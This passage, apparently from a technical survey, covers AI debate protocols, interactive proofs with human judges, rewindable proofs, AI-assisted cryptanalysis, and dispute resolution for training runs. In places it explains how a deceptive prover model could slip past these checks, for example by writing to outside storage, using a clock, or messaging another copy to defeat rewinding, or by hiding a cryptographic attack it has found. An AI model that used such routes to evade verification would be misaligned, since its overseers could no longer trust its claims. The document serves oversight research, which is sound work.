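Now suppose Alice is honest, her argument is stable, and Bob dishonestly gives her true claim a probability of 0. She loses the opening 1/16, but Bob must then give probabilities for the sub-claims. If he admits they are true, he contradicts himself and Alice receives 1/4. If he understates them, she picks the one he has understated most, and the human judgement exposes the error. Because the argument is stable, an understatement of *e* reduces her consistency reward by at most *e*, and she gets *e* back at the last stage. She therefore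 ends with at least 1/4, and Bob would have lost less by being honest.

### Stability

The guarantee for honest Alice depends on how much damage small errors in the sub-claims can do. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every *e*,

P[the rule gives the wrong answer] ≤ ρ × *e*

whenever each sub-claim, taken by itself, is wrong with probability at most *e*. The errors may be correlated in any way. The 2025 version used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a sub-claim is wrong given the truth of others, and that caused the error in the theorem.

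In the example of ten modules, Bob could say that each has a 10% chance of being faulty and arrange the probabilities so that exactly one always is. The program then never works, although he has misjudged each module by only 10 percentage points, so ρ is 10. An argument that rests on three tests, any two of which would be enough, is much more stable. If all three tests really passed, Bob can overturn the conclusion only by saying that at least two failed. If he says that exactly two always fail, with each pair equally likely, he gives each test a two-thirds chance of failing, so ρ is 1.5.

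The theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer all the sub-claims of a stable argument for the truth, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If she gives false answers, then for any small number η there is a Bob who keeps her average earnings to at most

(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

When η is small enough, an Alice who often lies earns less than an honest one, whether or not her false arguments are stable. But this result holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch any particular lie.

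### What the estimator has to spend

To keep Alice's gain that low, Bob's strategy may call on Alice's own strategy up to about

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²

times, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. The formula leaves out a constant factor.

Bob needs this much compute because he has to run Alice's strategy many times. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If a test built from Alice's strategy can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth by more than a small margin, the proof adjusts his probabilities to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. Bob's final strategy consists of all these adjustments, and he has to run Alice's strategy to apply them.

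Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists several things developers would need before they could use debate to argue that a system is safe, including a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments and evidence that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding well-rewarded strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

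Bob's work also grows with depth. For a lie to earn a smaller reward than the truth, η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(*d*+1). Since the formula divides by η², each extra level multiplies Bob's work by about ρ². The full tree of sub-claims grows by a factor of *q* per level, so Bob saves work only if ρ² is less than *q*, and only once the tree is deep enough to make up for the other factors.

| Rule for combining sub-claims | *q* | ρ | ρ² | *q* · 2^(3*q*) |
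|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1,536 |
| Two of three must hold, and all three do | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1,536 |
| Three of five must hold, and all five do | 5 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 163,840 |
| Three of five must hold, and four do | 5 | 2 | 4 | 163,840 |
| Three of five must hold, and only three do | 5 | 3 | 9 | 163,840 |

For the two-of-three rule with a 1,000-bit question and five levels, the formula gives about 12 trillion calls to Alice's strategy to guarantee that she answers 90% of questions correctly, if the missing constant is 1. The full tree has only 243 leaves. The number of calls doesn't fall below the number of leaves until a depth of about 113, where the tree has more than 10⁵³ leaves. The bound is even worse for arguments with many sub-claims, since 2^(3*q*) is about 10⁸⁹ for 99 sub-claims. A real Bob may need far fewer calls than the proof uses, but the proof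 as it stands doesn't guarantee a saving in any debate that people could hold.

An honest side with less compute than its adversary has a more basic problem, because each call means running Alice's strategy. If she uses 1,000 units of compute, an honest debater with 10 units can't make a single call. Even equal compute wouldn't be enough, because Bob must use a multiple of what Alice uses.

The theorem doesn't prove that a Bob with less compute must fail, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much he needs. But suppose a stronger Alice has enough compute to find the faulty module among the ten, while Bob still gives each a 90% chance of working. She picks the faulty one, says that 90% is too high, and earns 0.9. Her original claim was false and she has just exposed the flaw in it herself, yet her score is about fourteen times the 1/16 guaranteed to an honest Alice.

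A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same heuristics, but that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she will have arguments Bob can't defend against. He suggested making the two models similar and letting Bob see Alice's thoughts or context. A developer might manage this with two copies of one model, but not if the only trusted model is small.

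Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train the prover and the estimator using small Llama models and questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters all failed to learn reliably. In a sample debate, the sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way such models learn, but they also list model size as a limitation and don't regard the theory as refuted. They planted no hidden flaws, and because both roles started from the same model, the experiment can't show what happens when the estimator is weaker.

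### Letting chance pick the sub-claim

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, or know which one is false. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim under the agreed rule. Bob then checks whether the argument is stable enough. If it isn't, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random and the debate continues from there. After *d* levels, a person judges whether Alice answered the last sub-claim correctly.

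Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on some question are sound and support her conclusion, and she names 66 that do. If most of the 99 don't, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 must be false examples. Bob can draw one of the 66 at random, without having read any of them beforehand, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false example. Here ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

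If Alice names only 50 papers, a single bad one can overturn her conclusion. Bob's chance of finding it falls to 1 in 50, and ρ rises to 50. With the limit set at 4, he would reject the argument without looking at any papers. Alice needs to name at least 66 of the 99 papers to bring ρ under that limit.

For other rules, Bob may have to favour some sub-claims over others. Suppose a conclusion needs one laboratory result and at least two of three field studies to be right, and Alice says that all four are. Bob should pick the laboratory result 40% of the time and each field study 20% of the time. If the conclusion is false, either the laboratory result is wrong or at least two of the studies are. In both cases he has at least a 40% chance of picking something false, so ρ is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

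In general, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more and solves this problem:

minimise *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_q, so that Σ_{i∈S} *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every set *S* of answers whose reversal would overturn Alice's claim.

The smallest possible total weight is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument at Alice's answers. It equals ρ in the corrected definition of stability. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total.

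The weights come from research on how much of an input an algorithm must read. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) describes a procedure that compares a string of bits with an expected string. The procedure reads each bit with a probability equal to that bit's weight and rejects if any bit it reads differs. In the debate, Alice's answers serve as the expected string.

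### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice's current claim is false, but her answers to the sub-claims support it. Then some of those answers must be wrong, and correcting them all would overturn the claim. The wrong answers form one of the sets *S*, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, because Alice's argument passed the stability check. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

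At the next level Alice has to defend that wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies again. After *d* levels the debate reaches something a person can see is false with probability at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−*d*).

This argument doesn't depend on how much compute Alice has. It holds even if she knows Bob's weights exactly and chooses her lies as carefully as she likes, as long as she can't predict Bob's random choice and must commit to her answers before he makes it.

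If each of Alice's sub-claims rests on another 99 papers, and each of those on 99 more, the tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaves. With ρ = 4, Bob catches a lie in a single debate with probability at least 1/64. An adversary who needs to succeed only once might accept that risk, but running 293 debates raises the chance of catching the lie to 99%, and people judge 293 papers instead of 970,299. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but Bob would have to check the whole tree to find the flaw.

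If all 99 sub-claims had to be true, ρ would be 99, and ρ³ would equal the number of leaves. The savings for stable arguments are also limited. At ten levels, 4^10 is more than a million, and every debate ends with a question that a person must answer.

### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that a protocol can't improve much on ρ^*d* if it treats human judgement as an oracle. In their proof, they merge the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker that has unlimited computing power, sees the whole tree and can ask Alice any number of questions. They count only the checker's queries to the oracle, which include both the judge's and Bob's.

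In the three-level example, 66³ (287,496) leaf answers support Alice's conclusion. In a second world, where 17 of every 66 supporting sub-claims fail at each level, the conclusion is false, but only 17³ (4,913) of those leaf answers are different. A checker that asks about one of the 287,496 at random has a 1.7% chance of finding a changed answer. If it concentrates on certain leaves, the errors can lie elsewhere. For any method of choosing *m* questions, some set of changes overturns the conclusion and has a probability of at most *m*/ρ^*d* of being detected.

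The checker cannot tell the two worlds apart until it asks about one of the changed leaves, so it needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* questions to be right with probability 1 − ε in both. For 99% accuracy in the example, this means at least 58 questions, so the 293 debates are within about a factor of five of the best possible. The theorem assumes that every leaf is a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves.

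Giving the honest side more compute can't overcome this limit, because the proof already allows the checker unlimited compute. A better protocol would have to use another fact about human judgement. In other settings, complexity theorists have obtained much stronger protocols by using the inner workings of a computation instead of only querying it. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, since it would be like reading the code that produces a person's opinions.

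### Against an adversary with unlimited compute

| | Full transcript | Prover-estimator debate | Random sub-claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice defends a true claim against an unlimited Bob | Wins | Earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) | Wins |
| Honest Bob faces a false claim from an unlimited Alice | Wins | No guarantee | Catches her with probability at least ρ^(−*d*) |
| What honest Bob must compute | The whole checkable computation | A large multiple of Alice's work | The weights for each round |
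| Where the guarantee against lies applies | Every question | On average | Every question |

In prover-estimator debate, the compute gap hurts the honest side when Alice, the prover, is lying. This is the more dangerous case for someone deciding whether to trust an AI's work. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she is safe no matter how powerful Bob, the estimator, is.

Bob's strategy in that protocol also has to suit the particular Alice. If she changed her behaviour after training, Bob would still be prepared for her old strategy. With random sub-claims, Bob can use the same simple strategy against every Alice, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

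Finding the weights can take a lot of work, because the minimisation problem may have a separate condition for almost every one of the 2^*q* sets of answers. For a majority vote, the solution is a simple fraction. For a complicated rule with many sub-claims, a weak Bob might be unable to find it, though the difficulty comes from the rule and doesn't grow with Alice's compute.

### True claims that the honest side still loses

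The protocol with random sub-claims can reject the false argument that *x* is prime by limiting ρ. Alice needs both halves of the range to be free of factors, so ρ is 2 at every level. If the limit is 1.5, she loses as soon as she presents the argument. If the limit is 2, Bob has practically no chance of catching her over 1,000 levels. But a limit of 1.5 also defeats an honest Alice who uses this argument for a number that really is prime.

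For this reason Barnes didn't regard prover-estimator debate as a solution to her original examples. Any protocol can avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted one that could tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are long and delicate. The stability requirement rules out, for instance, proofs in which every step must be correct, because the errors add up. Her comments concern the 2025 version, but the corrected theorem and the protocol with random sub-claims still have this restriction.

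An honest debater may be able to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Barnes thought that the honest players in her trials with human debaters might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, proposed using questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another to test how often stable arguments exist. Only the debaters would see the proof, so they would have to persuade the judge by arguing from what makes a proof natural. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for less exact ones.

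Stability isn't enough if the honest debater can't answer the sub-claims. Li and colleagues' guarantee for a true claim requires Alice to find a suitable decomposition and give the correct answer at every point the debate might reach. In the three-level example, that means up to 297 answers in a single debate. Even a weak Alice has to know which papers are sound, whereas a weak Bob can draw them at random without understanding them.

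Irving explained in the discussion under his post why the theory needs this condition. Algebraic methods can rewrite a problem so that it has plenty of independent evidence for the right answer, which would make almost any argument stable. But Alice may be unable to work out what that evidence is.

For example, suppose honest Alice correctly claims that the composite number *x* has a factor no larger than its square root. She only has to say which half of the range contains the factor, then which half of that half, and so on until one number is left and the judge can divide *x* by it. Her claim depends on only one answer at each level, so ρ is 1, its lowest possible value. Alice always wins if she knows the factor, but if she can't factor *x*, she has to guess about 1,000 times and almost certainly loses.

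## Proofs that need no honest AI ally

Most of the protocols so far need an honest Bob. Only the debate with random sub-claims nearly avoids this, because the judge could pick the sub-claims at random without him. But the engineer with the rewritten program may trust no strong AI system. In that case, nobody on the judge's side can look for errors by Alice, who has 1,000 units of compute to the judge's 1.

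Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a judge can check claims made by a prover with far more compute. In an *interactive proof*, the judge questions a single prover and picks some of the questions at random. The judge is unlikely to accept a false claim even if the prover is dishonest, a property called soundness.

### Checking a computation layer by layer

Chen and colleagues build on a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in which the honest prover needs only polynomial time. The computation has to be a circuit of logic gates arranged in layers. Alice evaluates the whole circuit and states the output. The judge reduces her claim about the output to a claim about the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until the claim is about the input, which the judge can read.

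The reduction turns the values in a layer into a polynomial. Suppose a layer has only two gates, with values *a* and *b*. The line

*v*(*r*) = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

equals *a* at *r* = 0 and *b* at *r* = 1, but it also has a value at every other *r*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, then *v*(5) is −4. If Alice falsely claims that *b* is 1, her line gives 1 at the same point. Two different lines meet at most once, so a judge who picks *r* at random will almost always pick a point where her line is wrong. Larger layers need polynomials in more variables, and the arithmetic takes place modulo a large prime, but the principle is the same.

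At each layer, a short exchange replaces a claim about one random point with a claim about one random point in the layer below. If Alice's output is false, she escapes detection only if a random choice turns a false claim into a true one. Otherwise her final claim, about the input, is also false, and the judge catches her by computing the correct value.

For an input of *n* bits and a circuit of *S* gates in *D* layers, the judge needs time of the order of

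σ × (*n* + *D* × a power of log *S*)

to keep the chance of error below 2^(−σ). With a billion gates in 100 layers, log₂ *S* is only about 30, so the judge can do far less work than the circuit does. The saving disappears if almost every step has to wait for the one before it, because *D* is then nearly as large as *S*.

Soundness here depends on two different polynomials rarely agreeing, so it holds even if Alice has unlimited compute. But she has to cooperate, and an adversarial Alice can refuse to prove a true claim. A rejection therefore shows only that she failed to prove her claim.

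### Why the proof fails for human judgement

To move from one layer to the next, the judge uses a formula for each gate. For bits *x* and *y*, AND is *x* × *y* and NOT is 1 − *x*, and both formulas still work when *x* and *y* are other numbers. Human judgement has no such formula. A person can say whether study 0 or study 1 has a clear flaw, but the judge needs the value at *r* = 5, which doesn't correspond to any study. Guan and colleagues note that the classical proofs carry over if someone also supplies the oracle's values at these extra points. Nobody can supply those values when the oracle is human opinion.

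A cleverer protocol can't solve this for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out efficient proofs for arbitrary oracle computations. Suppose a computation asks 10,000 yes-or-no questions with unpredictable answers and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Alice can reverse the result by misreporting one answer, and the judge can't tell from the other 9,999 which one she changed. If the judge checks 200 answers at random, the chance of catching her is 2%. To have a 99% chance, the judge has to check 9,900 answers.

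Guan and colleagues add that efficient verification remains impossible even if soundness only has to hold against provers with limited compute, so cryptography can't solve the general case. Debate avoids this problem because an honest Bob can point the judge to the false answer.

### Computations that survive a few wrong answers

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues avoided the impossibility result by restricting the computation. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. This condition is related to stability in recursive debate, but it applies to the whole list of answers at once.

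The definition needs some care when one answer determines the next question. Suppose a wrong answer of "no flaw" lets a study into the caffeine review and leads to five follow-up questions that wouldn't otherwise have come up. If the list records people's true answers to those five, it contains one error, not six.

Suppose the review makes 10,000 judgements and is 1% robust, so that 100 wrong answers can't change its conclusion. Alice writes down every question and answer. If her conclusion is false but follows from her list, at least 101 of the answers must be wrong. The judge picks 200 entries at random and puts those questions to people. Each entry has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance of missing every error is at most

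(1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 13.4%.

Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks in one of their protocols, which gives the 200 when ε is 1%. With 459 checks the chance of missing every error falls below 1%, and with 1,375 it falls below one in a million. These numbers would be the same for ten million judgements, because only the fraction of wrong answers matters.

The calculation assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the judge rejects at the first mismatch. People are less consistent. If a second person disagrees with an honestly recorded answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice passes all 200 checks only 13.4% of the time. A practical version would have to reject only when there are clearly more mismatches than ordinary disagreement would produce.

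It isn't clear how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a liar can concentrate her false answers. Suppose a conclusion depends on all 1,000 answers, so that Alice needs to change only one of them, or 0.1%. If 101 people answer each question, she can overturn one majority by changing at most 51 of the 101,000 answers, or about 0.05%, which is a smaller fraction than before. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into robustness in general.

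This is a serious restriction for the engineer. If one function in 10,000 hides a backdoor, a single false "this function is safe" changes the verdict on the program, and 200 spot checks would find the backdoor only 2% of the time. Spot checks work much better for a claim such as "most of the error messages are clear", as long as the share of clear messages isn't close to half.

The judge also needs a description of the computation, even if the computation is too long to carry out. Chen and colleagues say that how to handle tasks people don't know how to do at all is an open problem.

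### Holding Alice to one list

Spot checks are useful only if Alice fixes her list before she learns which entries the judge will check. She must also show that the list leads to her conclusion. Chen and colleagues give four protocols for this. In the table, ℓ is the number of questions the computation asks and *d* is the number of levels of questions, where questions at each level may depend on answers from earlier levels. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors and the length of each question.

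| Protocol | Judge's time | Judge's questions to the oracle | Soundness | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | σ/ε | Statistical | ε-robust computation |
| Follow-up questions | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) | σ*d*/ε | Statistical | ε-robust computation |
| Hashed list | 1/ε + *n* | 1/ε | Computational | ε-robust computation |
| Committed polynomials | *n* | 1 | Computational | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial |

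When the questions don't depend on earlier answers, the input determines the correct list. Alice proves that this list supports her conclusion. She uses a kind of proof in which the judge reads only a few entries and almost always rejects a list that is far from any acceptable one. The judge asks people the questions in those entries. Alice then proves that they were the right questions using the layer-by-layer protocol, which works here because computing the questions doesn't require the oracle.

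Different answers at one level lead to different follow-up questions at the next, so Alice might switch between several plausible lists once she knows which entries the judge wants. Requiring her to send a checksum of each level at the start prevents this, because at most one of the lists close enough to the right one matches the checksum. This is a mathematical property of error-correcting codes, so more compute doesn't help her get around it.

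These two protocols save human time more reliably than computing time. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, the term εℓ*D* is a million. The judge can reduce it by checking more answers than necessary, since a computation that stays correct when 1% of answers are wrong also stays correct when 0.01% are. Setting ε to 0.01% cuts the term to 10,000, but it raises 1/ε, and with it the number of questions people must answer, from 100 to 10,000.

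The hashed list avoids this trade-off. Alice sends a *hash* of the list, a short fingerprint that later lets her reveal any entry and prove it was there from the start. To change an entry unnoticed, she would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist, but the protocol assumes she can't find one. In a single run, the judge may still accept a false claim with probability up to one half, so the judge has to repeat the protocol.

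The protocol with committed polynomials needs only one query, but a person could not answer it, because the query is for the value of the oracle's polynomial at a random point. Chen and colleagues suggest using the protocol for a database such as the web. In the example with two gates, *v*(5) is 5*b* − 4*a*, which depends on both values. Similarly, the value at a random point for a large database generally depends on all its entries. Unless somebody the judge trusts can supply that value, answering the single query may take more work than answering thousands of ordinary ones.

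### Restoring a saved state

In October 2026 Guan and colleagues proposed a way to hold Alice to her list without a hash or a checksum. A developer who runs a model on its own machines can save the model's state and restore it later. In a *rewindable interactive proof*, the judge uses this to question Alice repeatedly from the same point. In outline:

1. Alice carries out the computation and encodes the full record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records have encodings that differ in many places. She keeps the encoding to herself.
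2. The judge saves her state.
3. The judge asks for one symbol of the encoding, restores the saved state, and asks for another.
4. From these symbols the judge checks that the record follows the rules of the circuit and ends in the claimed output.
5. The judge picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers Alice's recorded answers with her help, and compares them with the oracle's.

If the judge asks for symbol 17 and then for symbol 5,000, Alice can't use the first question to choose her second answer, because the restored state contains no record of it. Her answers are therefore the same as if she had written down the whole encoding before the first question. The spot checks then work as before, however much compute she has.

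The judge reads the circuit once, and after that its running time grows roughly with the length of the input and output plus 1/ε. It makes about 1/ε oracle queries, and an honest Alice's work is proportional to the circuit's size. The judge is therefore as fast as with the hashed list, and the soundness is statistical.

Isolated copies of Alice, as in cross-examination, can play a similar role, though less efficiently. Guan and colleagues show how to convert a rewindable proof into one with two copies, where the second copy repeats just one of the answers. If the judge asks 100 questions, the guarantee for a single run allows a false claim to pass up to 99% of the time, even if the original proof never failed. Getting this limit below 1% would take 459 runs.

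Guan and colleagues emphasise that soundness fails if a cheating prover has outside storage that the judge doesn't restore. A model that can write to a file, use the web or leave a message for another copy could record the judge's first question and read it after the restore. The saved state must also include the model's source of random numbers. Even a clock could let Alice cheat, since she could answer from one list for the first minute and from another afterwards.

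A developer testing a model on a closed machine might meet this condition. It is much harder to meet when the model is an agent already working in the engineer's files, and a customer who reaches the model over the internet usually can't restore its state at all. Extra compute doesn't help Alice defeat the proof itself, but a more capable adversary may be better at finding a channel the judge has overlooked.

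### What rewinding costs

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with the digit classifier from the 2018 debate experiment as the oracle. Each query gives the classifier six pixels of an image and checks whether it would name a given digit. Each circuit makes between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ such queries about one image and outputs whether most of the answers are yes. The researchers chose 50 images on which the smallest circuit was at least 12.5% robust, and the median robustness was about 31%.

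The judge made a median of about 76 oracle queries, and this number hardly changed as the circuit grew to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) queries. The chance of accepting a false claim was at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The judge needed so few queries because the circuits were very robust. At ε = 1%, the same sampling rule would require 2,828 queries.

On a circuit with 256 queries, the judge's check took almost 7,000 times as long as evaluating the circuit directly. Checking became the faster method at about seven million queries, and at 67 million it took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with about 16 for direct evaluation. Both methods looked up the classifier's answers in a table, which takes a fraction of a nanosecond per answer. If each answer required running a model or asking a person, checking would become faster at far smaller sizes. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation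 on the larger circuits.

These circuits didn't need a prover. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a judge working alone could estimate a majority by sampling about as many answers. The protocol becomes necessary when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which these circuits didn't do. The prover was also an ordinary program, so the experiment doesn't show what resources it takes to save and restore a large model, or whether a language model could follow the protocol.

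In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues compared rewinding with Flock, a fast cryptographic proof system for computations without an oracle. Replacing the hashing in Flock's underlying proof with rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest instance, the prover took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. A cheating prover in Flock can retry offline until the random challenges happen to suit it, and more compute lets it retry faster, so the default setting is meant to require about 2¹²⁸ units of work. A rewound prover gets one attempt per run, in front of the judge, so a success chance of 2⁻⁴⁰ is low enough. With offline retries that chance would be too high, because an adversary making a billion attempts a second would expect to succeed within about 20 minutes.

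### When the adversary may be the better cryptanalyst

Each of the two computationally sound protocols fails if Alice can solve a particular problem. For the hashed list, she needs to find two different inputs with the same hash. For the committed polynomials, she needs to solve the Short Integer Solution problem (SIS). This means finding small whole numbers, not all zero, so that multiplying each vector in a given set by its own number and adding the results gives zero modulo some number. SIS is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

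The honest side can easily allow for a known gap in compute. Each extra bit of security doubles the work of the best known attack, so ten more bits cancel a thousandfold advantage. But the honest side can't allow for a better attack that only the adversary knows. The judge can avoid this risk by using statistical soundness, which takes more computing time, or rewinding, which requires control of Alice's machine.

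A spy can record encrypted messages now and break them in ten years, but a lying prover needs the attack before the judge gives a verdict. Attacks that people discover later are therefore less of a problem for these proofs than for encryption, and the danger is that Alice already has an attack when the judge decides.

AI systems have become useful for finding attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the standard. Neither affects systems in use, and Chen and colleagues' protocols don't rely on HAWK or AES.

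In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which the internet depends. The researchers found the flaws while testing unreleased models. The companies say that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices. Both reported the findings to the government and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

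The statement doesn't name any algorithm or describe the methods. It also doesn't say exactly when the researchers made the discoveries, how much compute they used, or how much of the work the models did. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings weaken the affected standards or break them completely. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the US National Security Agency's warning, which refers only to "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Nobody else Tsai quotes comes closer to naming the systems, and Prince's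 advice isn't an official confirmation.

The joint statement is therefore not evidence that hash functions or SIS are weak, and Chen and colleagues' protocols use neither RSA nor elliptic curves. Anthropic's separate lattice papers are more closely related to SIS. Johnson reports that these papers suggest the mathematics behind two post-quantum algorithms may be weaker than expected, though not weak enough to stop using the algorithms. Johnson doesn't mention an attack on SIS. But the joint statement shows that work with unreleased models can uncover weaknesses in cryptography that the public still relies on. The public learned of these weaknesses because the companies chose to announce them, and a deceptive model with the same knowledge would have no reason to do so.

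AI cryptanalysis could also help the honest side. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that it has arrived at a good time, while the world is moving to new algorithms. People can have more confidence in the problems that survive, unless AI undermines all of them. But this confidence is justified only if the systems that look for attacks are about as capable as the adversary and report what they find.

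A reported attack can be easy to confirm. Green (2026), in *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weakened version of the scheme and see within hours that it works. Subtler improvements, such as the one on AES, are harder to check. A computer-checkable proof helps, but experts often still have to check that the theorem states the right thing. A report of no attack is even harder to confirm. If the judge asks Alice to test the hash function that her own proof depends on and she reports finding nothing, the judge can't tell whether she failed to find an attack or hid one.

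## Dispute systems built for a poorer honest party

A judge who can't tell which of several AI systems is honest may still be confident that at least one of them is. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) built a practical system on this assumption in *Refereed delegation of computation*. A client with a weak computer sends the same program to several servers. If they all return the same result, the client accepts it. If two results differ, a referee, who can be the client, works out which server is wrong without running the whole program.

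A majority vote gives the right answer only if most of the servers are honest. With a referee, one honest server is enough. But if every server lies, the referee accepts a false result.

The referee uses the halving procedure to find the first step where the servers' accounts of the computation differ, then carries out that step and rejects the server that got it wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum wrote a prototype, Quin, for ordinary Windows programs and found it efficient enough to use with commercial cloud servers.

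### Committing to every intermediate state

In the earlier example of a million-step program with a billion bits of memory, the referee had to look at 20 snapshots of the memory, or 20 billion bits. To reduce this amount, a server divides its memory into small pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With one 256-bit hash per snapshot, the 20 snapshots shrink to 5,120 bits.

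At the disputed step, a server reveals only the pieces of memory that the step uses and the hashes that connect them to the top hash. If it alters a piece, the top hash no longer matches. As with the hashed list of answers, the soundness is computational.

A server can also commit to its entire history by building another tree over the hashes of its memory after every step. It sends the top hash before the dispute begins and must then prove that each midpoint it states belongs to that history. This prevents a dishonest server from inventing a convenient midpoint after it learns which half of the run its opponent is challenging.

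Refereed delegation closes the gap between the referee and the servers, but it still assumes that an honest server can afford the disputed computation.

### Finding one wrong operation in a training run

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to neural networks in *Verde*. Suppose a client pays two companies to train the same network on the same data, and they return different weights. One company may have skipped some of the training or planted a backdoor.

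The trainers could hash the network after every training step, but for a model with 8 billion parameters each hash takes about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. Over 8,000 steps that would add about 33 hours. In Verde, they save only occasional checkpoints and fill in the rest if there is a dispute:

1. Each trainer saves 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps, and sends their hashes to the referee. The referee finds the first checkpoint at which they differ.
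2. The trainers rerun the 400 steps before it and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. The referee again finds the first difference.
3. They rerun those 20 steps and hash the network after each one, which identifies the first disputed step.
4. A training step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices. The trainers send a hash for each operation, covering its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
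5. If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the client's description of the network. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the checkpoint or operation it came from. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

With 20 checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model, which take a few hundred gigabytes to store, each trainer repeats about 5% of the run. Using 100 checkpoints cuts the repeated work to about 1% but increases the storage to a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, and can reduce this further by splitting a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones.

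This works only if honest trainers get exactly the same bits, which graphics processors (GPUs) don't guarantee. They round after each addition, and different GPU models add numbers in different orders. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operations that always adds numbers in the same order. The table shows how much longer computations take with RepOps than with standard software.

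| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

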